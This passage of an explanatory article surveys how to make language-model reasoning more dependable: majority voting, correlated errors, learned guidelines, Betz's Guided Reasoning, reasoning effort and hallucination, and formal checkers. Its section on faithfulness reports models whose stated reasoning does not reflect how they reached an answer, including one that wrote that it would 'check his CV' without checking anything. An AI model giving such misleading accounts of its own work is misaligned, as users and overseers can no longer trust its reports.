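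Voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten attempts because these bring most of the gain. Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. It also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM correctly answered no in one attempt but used inaccurate population figures for that city and Albany, New York.

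The mathematics is older than computers. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, a majority of voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more often than not. If n is odd and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

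Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. With five attempts that are each right 70% of the time, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct attempts are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, so voting makes the system less accurate than a single attempt.

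The original theorem also assumes exactly two possible answers, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes. Maths problems have many possible wrong answers, which makes it easier for the correct one to win the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are scattered. Suppose each of five independent attempts has a 40% chance of being right and no two wrong attempts agree. Two correct attempts are then enough to win, and the chance of getting at least two is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 66.3%.

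The size of the majority matters too. With two possible answers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

When each attempt has a 70% chance of being right (p = 70%), a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time, a 4–1 vote 92.7% and a 3–2 vote only 70%, the same as a single attempt. Wang and colleagues also found that answers were more accurate when more of the attempts agreed, so a developer could have the system decline to answer when the attempts disagree.

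### When the attempts share an error

These calculations assume that the chance of success is the same for every question. A model with an average accuracy of 70% might always get the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, and then voting would not improve its accuracy. Or it might have a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. If each question has two possible answers, a vote among five attempts would then raise its accuracy to only 74.6%, instead of 83.7%.

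If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, sampling more attempts makes that answer more certain to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines this effect on hard science problems. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports twelve experiments with small models on maths problems. On 3–10.5% of the prompts, the model's single most likely reasoning chain was right and the vote was wrong. In one experiment, the vote was less accurate overall than the single chain.

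Varying the prompt makes a model's errors somewhat less alike. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model with three different inputs to classify speakers at city council meetings. Each version was right 85–87% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

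Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select it.

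*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss with nine models that judged texts. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, and even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

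where γ is the correlation between voters. With nine judges and their average correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

### Following a learned guideline

A model using a chain of thought picks its own steps each time, so it can repeat a mistake it made on a similar question. *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to give the model a guideline drawn from earlier attempts. The model first answers a set of training questions whose answers are known. It extracts the steps that worked from its correct attempts, and uses its wrong ones to identify typical mistakes and ways to prevent them. It then merges these notes into one guideline for that type of task. On a new question, the model carries out one step at a time and checks each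 result against the mistakes listed for that step before continuing. The paper calls this check "refinement".

In one task, the model has to name a shape from drawing commands. In the example, they draw lines from (20, 40) to (50, 10), then to (80, 40) and back to (20, 40). At the second of five steps, GPT-4o overlooked that the path ended where it began, counted only two segments and classified the shape as a line. The guideline contained a warning about this mistake and an instruction to compare the first and last points. The model did so, counted three corners and correctly identified the shape as a triangle.

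Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They used a quarter of the questions to learn the guidelines and the rest for the test. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| Chain of thought with worked examples | 78.9% | 75.1% | 49.6% |
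| Guideline, all in one go | 79.9% | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Guideline, step by step | 80.2% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| Guideline, step by step with refinement | 86.2% | 80.0% | 58.4% |

For GPT-4o, the guideline alone was only slightly better than worked examples, and most of the further gain came from combining separate steps with refinement. Llama did best when it received the guideline and answered in one go. Refinement lowered its score by about five points, probably because a weak model often replaces a correct step with a wrong one. Too much refinement also hurt the stronger models. GPT-4o did best with one round per step and GPT-4o mini with two.

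Learning from past attempts was especially useful for GPT-4o mini. When it planned its own steps and then carried them out with refinement, it averaged 63.4%, lower than with a plain chain of thought. GPT-4o reached 80.9% with the same method.

The paper's method beats the alternatives on average but not on every task, although the paper claims that it beats them consistently. On a test of logical fallacies, GPT-4o mini scored 74.3% with a plain chain of thought and 67.9% with the guideline. With a guideline learned from a task about translation errors, it scored only 53.5%. A guideline therefore suits a company that has many past questions with verified answers and whose chatbot gets the same kinds of question every day. The company's guideline for leave might include a step for finding any cap on the days carried over, with a warning not to report that all unused days carry over.

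### Betz's Guided Reasoning

In all these methods, one model does the reasoning, even if a program around it organises the work. *Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) gives the organising role to a separate agent. Gregor Betz, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Logikon AI, defines a Guided Reasoning system as one with a guide agent and at least one client agent, in which the guide systematically interacts with the clients, primarily to make their reasoning follow a given method. The method can consist of standards, model examples or detailed rules. By this definition, a search tool isn't a guide, even if its results improve a model's reasoning. The agents needn't be AI systems. Betz's examples include a child who helps a grandmother with a crossword and accounting software that leads a small firm through its tax return.

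Betz bases the case for using one AI system to guide another on four assumptions:

1. AI systems should give correct answers and explain them.
2. They can explain an answer faithfully only if it is based on explicit reasoning.
3. Poor reasoning makes them less able to answer correctly.
4. A system with expert knowledge of a subject may not be able to follow an advanced method of reasoning.

Betz concludes that developers should build specialists in reasoning methods to work with specialists in particular subjects. This depends mainly on the fourth assumption, because an expert that could follow the method wouldn't need a guide. The assumption is plausible for Zephyr 7B, the small client model in Betz's example, but less plausible for a large reasoning model. The condition in the second assumption is necessary but not sufficient, because the stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

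#### Deciding whether to answer

Betz first describes a deliberately simple guide that helps the client decide whether to suspend judgement. In the example, a user asks whether a friend with Klinefelter syndrome should give up a weekly glass of wine. The guide rephrases the question in several ways, e.g. by describing the syndrome as having an extra X chromosome. The client answers each version separately with a chain of thought, and the guide compares the answers. If they conflict, the client tells the user that it doesn't understand the problem. The client also receives a record of the process, so it can show the user which version led to which answer.

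Like self-consistency, this procedure checks whether answers from several attempts agree, but it also varies the wording of the question. This can expose an answer that depends on a particular word, but not a mistake that the client makes under every wording.

In Betz's example, the record also doesn't establish the client's explanation that it failed to recognize that Klinefelter syndrome involves an extra X chromosome. The conflicting answers are consistent with that explanation, but they could also occur if the client can define the syndrome correctly and answers questions about alcohol erratically.

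#### Weighing arguments

Logikon's default guide has the client weigh arguments for and against each possible answer:

1. The client suggests alternative answers and brainstorms the pros and cons of each.
2. The guide turns this text into an argument map. It identifies the central issue, extracts the reasons and sorts them into lists of pros and cons. It then estimates how strongly each claim supports or opposes every other claim, and keeps the strongest links.
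3. The client rates how plausible each claim is. It starts with the leaves, which are claims that no other claim supports or opposes, and works up to the central claim. At each stage it considers only those supporting and opposing claims that it has already rated plausible.
4. The client drafts an answer that reflects the ratings.

Betz illustrates the third step with a map of seven claims, in which A is the central claim:

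| Claim | What the client considers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| B | Nothing, as B is a leaf | Implausible |
| E, F and G | Nothing, as they are leaves | Plausible |
| C | E supports it | Plausible |
| D | G supports it and F opposes it | Implausible |
| A | C opposes it | Implausible |

B and D don't affect A because the client rated them implausible. The order ensures that the client examines every reason before relying on it, but the ratings are still the model's own judgements, and no formula determines that F outweighs G. If the client had decided the other way, D would have counted towards A's rating, and the result might have been different. The cutoff is also abrupt, since a claim just short of plausible counts for nothing.

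#### The Mercedes example

In Betz's sample record, Bob needs a reliable and cheap car and wonders whether to buy a Mercedes. The client rates buying one as "rather implausible" and looking at other brands as "rather plausible". These ratings seem sensible, but the record lists "Mercedes cars are expensive" as a reason to buy one.

The claim is true, so the client was right to rate it plausible, but the guide should have linked it as an argument against the purchase. The guide sets the links when it draws the map. The later ratings cover the plausibility of claims but not the direction of links, so a misclassified argument can pass through every remaining step. The error did no visible harm here because the other objections were strong enough, but in a closer case it could have reversed the answer.

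The record has other faults. It uses the existence of Toyota, Honda and Subaru to support the claim that Bob may struggle to find a cheap car, although these brands would make finding one easier. It also rates it plausible that Bob plans to sell the car later, which the brainstorming had mentioned only as a possibility. The final list of reasons to buy a Mercedes omits reliability, one of Bob's two requirements.

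Readers can find these mistakes in the record, which would be much harder if the system had produced only a recommendation. But the record's orderly format could also make readers less suspicious of its contents.

Betz's report explains the design but doesn't test whether it makes answers more accurate. Chen and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence that prescribed steps can help, because their tasks had definite answers and their guidelines came from past mistakes rather than a general method for weighing arguments. In Betz's example, the guide runs on Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the client model, so the pair might do better than the client alone just because the guide is a stronger model. A fair test would also include the larger model answering by itself with the same amount of computation as the pair.

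### From prompts to training

Researchers saw early on that models might learn such methods in training. Wang and colleagues suggested training a model on the answers it reached most often across several attempts, so that it would later need only one. Zhou and colleagues doubted that prompting was the best way to teach reasoning, because it gives the model instructions but no feedback.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learn from this kind of feedback through reinforcement learning, the method that also trains search agents. The model writes many chains of thought for problems that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Chains that lead to a correct result earn a reward. This teaches the model to split up problems, check intermediate results and start again when an approach fails, so users no longer have to ask for these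 steps in the prompt.

As with search agents, a reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model got there by skill or luck, so the chain about the penguins would earn the full reward. Developers can also reward individual steps, but they then need a reliable way to score each one.

A smaller model can learn from a reasoning model's output. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on text that R1 had produced. Chen and colleagues compared this version, given an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, with the original Llama model following guidelines extracted from R1's reasoning. The original model with guidelines did better on their tasks. However, it had instructions for each type of task, whereas the retrained model had only its general training. The result is a reason to keep using written guidelines for narrow, recurring tasks, but it doesn't show that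 guidelines would beat training when the task is unfamiliar.

Voting now adds less than it did in 2022. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains on newer models level off after a few attempts and that accuracy sometimes falls when there are many. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a vote among eight attempts raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for other models. The gain was smaller for reasoning models mainly because they already answered about 95% of the questions correctly, leaving fewer errors to correct. In both groups, the vote removed roughly a quarter of the errors. But on the questions where a vote could still change the result, the reasoning models' wrong answers were more alike than the other models', which made the vote less useful. For example, a reasoning model that gets the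 employee's carry-over wrong may well give the same wrong number in all eight attempts.

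## Does guided reasoning make answers more dependable?

Reasoning helps a great deal when the answer follows from the question, as in a maths problem, and less when the model has to recall a fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tried both kinds of question on the same reasoning models. They compared each model's normal answers with those it gave when the prompt forced it to leave its reasoning section empty. MATH contains competition problems. TriviaQA and Natural Questions ask for facts, and the models had no sources to consult:

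| Model | MATH, without / with reasoning | TriviaQA, without / with | Natural Questions, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% / 80.9% | 45.2% / 60.1% | 24.6% / 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6% / 85.8% | 41.4% / 55.1% | 23.1% / 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5% / 64.9% | 11.8% / 12.7% | 6.8% / 7.4% |

With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained 55 percentage points in maths but only 15 and 6 on the two sets of factual questions. The smallest model gained almost nothing on any of the three tests. A model with an empty reasoning section can still work through a problem in its answer, which may be why two of the three models still solved most of the maths problems. But these models learned to reason before answering, so removing the reasoning may make them look worse than a model trained to answer directly.

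### When the answer follows from the prompt

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about small worlds whose state a program tracks exactly, so the program can also mark the answers. The worlds are rooms on a grid with doors, fires and floods; chess positions; and logs of software work in a Linux terminal. They count any false answer about a world as a hallucination, including reasoning errors, which Fan and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

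The results list some models twice, once with the label "(T)", which stands for thinking at a medium setting. These are the hallucination rates with reasoning off and at that setting:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6, off / medium | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off / medium | GPT-5.5, off / medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 33.3% / 24.7% | 39.7% / 19.8% | 48.3% / 0.3% |
| Terminal | not tested / 15.7% | 20.8% / 17.8% | 13.6% / 5.9% |
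| Grid, all levels | 5.9% / 6.4% | 7.2% / 7.7% | 4.8% / 5.0% |
| Grid, hard subset | 19.5% / 17.8% | 20.0% / 17.9% | not tested / 17.1% |

Reasoning helped most in chess, where GPT-5.5 went from missing nearly half the questions to missing almost none. But the models had about 16,000 tokens for reasoning with it on and could write only 256 tokens with it off, which left little room to work out a position two moves ahead. The chess figures therefore mostly reflect the difference between some reasoning and none. For the terminal tasks, Liu and colleagues describe the gap between the two groups of models as an upper bound on the difference in capability.

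On the grid, reasoning made almost no difference overall. It helped the two Claude models read a scene correctly but made them worse at predicting consequences, such as whether a gate stays open once the weight is off its pressure plate. Opus 4.6's error rate on these causal questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 19.7% to 24.0% at the medium setting and 27.1% at the maximum. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate state. GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions hardly changed at any setting, so the problem may be limited to particular models.

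The hard subset consists of twelve combinations of level and text format on which at least five models had error rates of 20% or more. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 improved slightly on average, doing better on seven combinations, worse on three and the same on two. On a level where a notice board gives false timings for a flood, reasoning cut the error rate from 46.7% to 39.6%. On another, where the notice board is accurate, the rate rose from 42.0% to 46.1%.

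In the terminal tasks, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose with each increase in reasoning, from 79.2% with reasoning off to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 got nearly all its gain from the lowest reasoning setting. Both models still had trouble with questions whose correct answer was that the log was inconclusive. GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of these correctly without reasoning, 76.9% at the medium setting and 84.3% at the high one. There are only about a hundred such questions, so the drop at the medium setting amounts to about four answers.

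Writing code combines the two kinds of task. The logic of a program follows from the request, but the names of packages and functions are facts that the model has to recall. HalluHard tests only the names, not whether the programs work. Switching reasoning on lowered the share of coding answers with an invented name from 50.3% to 41.2% for GPT-5 and from 36.8% to 32.2% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 67.8% to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

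### When the answer depends on a fact

A chain of thought can help a model recall a fact it learned in training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered two sets of 1,000 short questions without sources. Every model did better with reasoning on, even though nearly all the questions were about a single fact and there was little to split into steps. Reasoning didn't seem to help more on the questions that needed several steps, but there were too few of them to be sure.

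Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct (pass@100) is 63%. This measure is useful for finding out whether a fact is stored in the model's parameters. But a user who asks once has only a 1% chance of getting a correct answer, so a large gain in pass@100 is little help in judging how far to trust a single answer.

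The reasoning on these questions was mostly a list of related facts and candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k. But the model supplies the facts itself, and some are invented. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact with a search and found that reasoning with invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

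Letting a model reason helps it recall facts, but making it reason for longer adds much less. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without sources, varying how long they reasoned. Most of the models were told to answer only if they were sure. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved, but mainly because the smallest reasoning budgets had cut their reasoning short.

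Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned more. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93.1% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

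Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. In one example, the reasoning first dated an event to "maybe in 2005" and later described the year as fairly certain, with no new evidence in between. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning was over eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers probably appeared later in absolute terms.

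They also give a theoretical reason for the small gains. Without sources, a model has to recall an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from its parameters, and reasoning can't add to what they contain. But a quick answer may draw on much less than the parameters contain, so this limit is consistent with the gains that Gekhman and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that some reasoning can be better than none.

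#### Reasoning effort on HalluHard

HalluHard's long answers show a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues tested three models without search, with reasoning on and off. Averaged over the four fields, reasoning lowered the hallucination rate of GPT-5 from 71.8% to 64.8% and that of GPT-5.2 from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from the legal questions, and its rate in medicine rose slightly.

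They varied the amount of reasoning only for the legal questions:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Even a little reasoning helped GPT-5.2 considerably, but its rate then rose and fell again. I wouldn't read much into the rise of almost five points from low to medium, which would be unlikely to occur by chance only if the claims were independent, and they aren't. Opus 4.5's rate was practically the same at all three settings.

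Fan and colleagues think that models with more reasoning write longer and more detailed answers, which creates more opportunities for error. That would explain a larger number of errors, but not necessarily a higher hallucination rate, because the rate is a share of claims and the judge checked at most five per answer. Longer answers raise the rate only if the extra claims are riskier than the rest. The source counts don't suggest that they are, since GPT-5.2 cited the most sources at high effort (920, compared with 798 at low effort) and had its lowest hallucination rate there. The number of errors may still matter more than the rate to a reader who has to check everything. An answer with 20 claims and a 45% rate contains nine unsupported claims on average, twice as many as an answer with ten claims at the same rate.

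Reasoning can also affect whether a model answers at all. In Fan and colleagues' separate set of short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning on, especially about obscure but real items. The DeepSeek model abstained less often with reasoning on, as did most of the Qwen models when they received insufficient context. A developer therefore can't assume that reasoning will make a model more or less cautious.

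### What a prompt adds to a model that already reasons

In 2022, examples with written steps raised PaLM's score on school maths problems by 39 percentage points. Ma and Hewitt tested how much the phrase "think step-by-step" helps models that already reason by default. It raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models. On maths questions, accuracy fell by up to one point for GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3 and the small R1 model.

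Ma and Hewitt conclude that training has already taught models to reason well about maths, while their reasoning for recall can still improve. Their results for GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, don't fully support this conclusion. The phrase raised its maths score from 90.4% to 91.6%, a statistically significant gain that was slightly larger than the model's gains on the factual questions. All these effects are so small that a developer could reasonably leave the phrase out.

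Training helped more than the prompt did. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and its accuracy on new questions from that set rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

Prompts that prescribe a particular style of reasoning can have larger effects, including harmful ones. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompts with Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for very brief notes at each step. On the same 120 maths problems, Chain of Draft raised the score of Phi-4 Mini Reasoning from 83 to 98 but lowered that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 88 to 56. Another prompt left Qwen's score at 88, although ten answers changed from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong.

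Zhang and Zhang then tried a prompt that allowed at most three short lines of reasoning. Qwen followed it so strictly that it typically wrote four or five tokens, little more than the answer. Its score fell by about 51 points on average over three rounds with 60 new problems. Phi, a reasoning model, never kept to three lines and typically wrote over 900 tokens. It still gained 18 points when its output was limited to 2,048 tokens, apparently because it was more likely to finish before the limit. When the limit was doubled, it gained only about 7 points.

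Even that gain came partly from the scoring program, which could accept a number from the middle of Phi's reasoning as its answer. When one of the authors checked whether the responses settled on the right answer, the gain at the lower limit shrank to between 3 and 10 points. These are small open-weight models, and larger ones may follow such instructions more sensibly. But a company that changes its model should retest its reasoning prompts, because a prompt that helped the old model may make the new one's answers worse.

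### How reasoning over a supplied text goes wrong

The employee's question about leave requires reasoning over a text that the chatbot has been given. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined this kind of reasoning one step at a time in *GRACE*. Ten models answered questions with a written chain of thought, and people then marked each step in 437 of the chains. A step passes if the text supports every claim in it or if the claim follows validly from the text. Two of the four question sets require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two come from logic sections of exams.

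Between 44% and 49% of the steps failed on the Wikipedia questions, and around 30% failed on the exam questions. These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three judge models had disagreed. The kinds of error are therefore more informative than the rates. With Wikipedia passages, the most common error, at 46.2% of faulty steps, was a claim that no passage supported. Other steps contradicted a passage, attached a fact to the wrong person or thing, or overlooked available evidence.

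In the exam questions, two errors were equally common, at 34.4% each. The model either drew a conclusion stronger than the premises allowed or misread what the argument claimed. A chatbot would make the first error if the handbook said that managers may approve extra days in exceptional cases and the chatbot concluded that the employee can carry over all seven.

Of the chains with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The faulty step may not have affected the answer, a later step may have corrected the error, or the answer may have come from the model's training data, which is quite possible with questions about Wikipedia. A company that tests its chatbot only on final answers will miss many of these errors, and they may lead to wrong answers when a question is slightly different.

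Training that rewards only the final answer can make the reasoning steps worse. When Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters this way, its answer score rose from 17.7 to 39.1 on the Wikipedia questions and from 50.7 to 53.5 on the exam questions, but the share of steps that passed fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded supported steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answer scores rose slightly further. The step measurements are partly circular, because a model that judged the steps had also helped label the data behind the reward, but the answer scores don't have this problem. In the larger models they trained, rewarding only the answer raised or lowered the share of steps that passed by about two percentage points.

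### Is the stated reasoning faithful?

Every step in a chain of thought can be sound and supported even if those steps didn't produce the answer. Suppose the employee writes, "I think it's five days, but please check." The chatbot sets out the allowance, the days taken and the cap, and arrives at five. It may have worked this out, or it may have adopted the employee's guess and then written steps to justify it. The text would look the same in both cases. As Pham and colleagues make clear, GRACE can't distinguish them, because it compares the steps with the source and not with the model's computation.

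Researchers usually test this by changing a detail, such as removing the employee's guess or replacing it with "seven days", and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer follows the guess but the stated reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, describes this problem, as does a 2025 Anthropic paper on reasoning models with almost the same title.

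In a newer experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the question but replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with this filler on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of factual questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length made a difference. In 2022, a row of dots had not improved LaMDA's accuracy on maths problems, but LaMDA hadn't been trained to reason at length, and the task was different.

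So a reasoning model can use the extra tokens for computation that their words don't describe. But the filler never matched real reasoning, and the experiment with the list of facts shows that the content matters too. The written reasoning therefore seems to be only part of what produces the answer. The filler test shows only what the model can do with meaningless text, and the model might rely less on hidden computation when it writes its own reasoning.

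After Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better, they saw no consistent improvement in its reasoning. It often just stated the right answer sooner, so reading its reasoning wouldn't explain why it was right more often. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the same model wrote "We can check his CV", which looks like a record of checking, but it had no access to a CV or anything else and checked nothing.

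#### What this means for Betz's argument

This evidence is consistent with Betz's assumption that a faithful explanation requires explicit reasoning. But explicit reasoning isn't enough to make an explanation faithful, so the case for guidance requires some other reason to trust the explanation.

One reply is that Guided Reasoning doesn't depend on the client's own account of what it did. The guide runs the procedure, and the record shows what the client received and returned at each stage. In a free chain of thought, the model can ignore its earlier steps without leaving any trace. It may also fail to follow the procedure it was told to use, as when Phi disregarded the three-line limit.

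A recorded procedure is also easy to test. In Betz's seven-claim map, the client rated D implausible, so D had no influence on the central claim, A. An inspector could change D's rating to plausible, run the last stage again and see whether A's rating changes. If A gets the same rating whatever arguments the client receives, the client would probably have given that rating without the map, so the map doesn't explain the answer.

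This reply works for the links between stages but not for what happens inside them. The client's stated reasons for a rating may be as unfaithful as any other chain of thought. Smaller stages leave less to take on trust, and ordinary software can handle some of them entirely. For the leave question, the model could supply only the allowance, the days taken and the cap, quoting the handbook for the allowance and the cap. A program would then calculate min(25 − 18, 5) = 5. The explanation of the arithmetic would be faithful because it would show the calculation the program ran. The model might still have picked the wrong cap, but the employee could check it against section 6.

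## Can a checker catch the errors that remain?

The program that calculates min(25 − 18, 5) always does the arithmetic correctly, but its result can still be wrong if the model gives it the wrong numbers. Other checkers have similar limits. A checker compares an answer, or a step towards one, with formal rules, the judgement of a model trained to recognise bad steps, a source, or a second attempt by the same model, and it can catch only the errors that this comparison exposes.

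### Formal rules

The strictest checks use formal logic. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes LogicGuide, a tool that stops a model from writing invalid inferences. The model first translates the text into logic. It names the objects, their properties and their relations, turns each sentence into an axiom, and sets a goal to prove or disprove.

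The model then reasons in ordinary language, but before each step it writes a marker that activates Peano, a theorem-proving program. Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the axioms and earlier conclusions. Software blocks any token that couldn't be part of a listed conclusion, and the model chooses among the remaining tokens by its usual probabilities. The model then restates the step in ordinary words and continues.

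The method greatly improved the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now obsolete. On ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false questions with randomly generated rules, their accuracy rose from chance to about 80%. On 60 new problems about which calendar events an assistant may or must schedule, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 80.0%. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model, did worse on ProofWriter with the method than without it because its translations were often inconsistent.

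A model can make one valid inference after another without reaching the goal. It can also reject a valid result. In one problem with made-up rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep, but then stopped because it treated this as a contradiction.

LogicGuide also helps filter out lucky guesses, which a reward for correct answers can't detect. When Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on its own unguided solutions that reached the right answer, the model didn't improve meaningfully, because true-or-false questions are easy to guess. Training it only on solutions that Peano certified raised its accuracy to as much as 86%.

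#### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Peano certifies the inferences but can't certify the translation. Suppose the handbook contains the sentence "Nobody on probation may carry over leave", and the model drops the negation:

Correct translation: OnProbation(x) → not MayCarryOver(x)

Model's translation: OnProbation(x) → MayCarryOver(x)

Dana is on probation. From the model's version of the rules, Peano derives that Dana may carry over leave. The model's version is wrong, because the company's actual rules don't let people on probation carry over leave. But the proof is valid, so running it again won't catch the error.

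In Poesia and colleagues' tests, guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation. More often, a bad translation left the model unable to prove anything, for example because it had used two names for one relation. That failure is safer, because models that ran out of inferences declined to answer 78% of the time, even though no example in the prompt showed this. I wouldn't expect a rate as low as 1.6% for a staff handbook, because the test problems consist of sentences like "Every dog is a mammal", which are much easier to translate than a clause about exceptional circumstances.

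Mathematicians face the same problem with proof assistants such as Lean. A small program at Lean's core checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs, but people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. If a model does the translation, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires a reader who knows Lean.

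#### Checking company policies

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to test a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. They became generally available in August 2025. A language model drafts formal rules from a policy document, and the company's staff review and test them. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the terms of those rules. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on further assumptions. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%.

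The staff can correct Dana's missing negation once, for all future questions, but the service has to translate each new question without their help. If Dana writes "I joined in the spring", the service has to work out whether she is still on probation. It can compare several translations and report an ambiguity when they differ, but this won't catch a mistake that all of them share.

Some rules don't need logic. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tests a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. An ordinary program picks the cards, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model must also declare the claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers it used. The checker tests whether the evidence exists, whether the names and numbers appear in the program's output, and whether the evidence is the kind that type of claim requires.

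Before any corrections, 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims failed the check, as did 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's. A claim can fail without being false. Nearly all of Sonnet's failures came from citing the wrong type of evidence, and the number test rejects "2400.0" if the program printed "2400.00". The checker can also miss real errors because it examines only what the model declares, so a claim can pass even if its prose contains a false number that the model left off its list.

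### Scoring the steps of an argument

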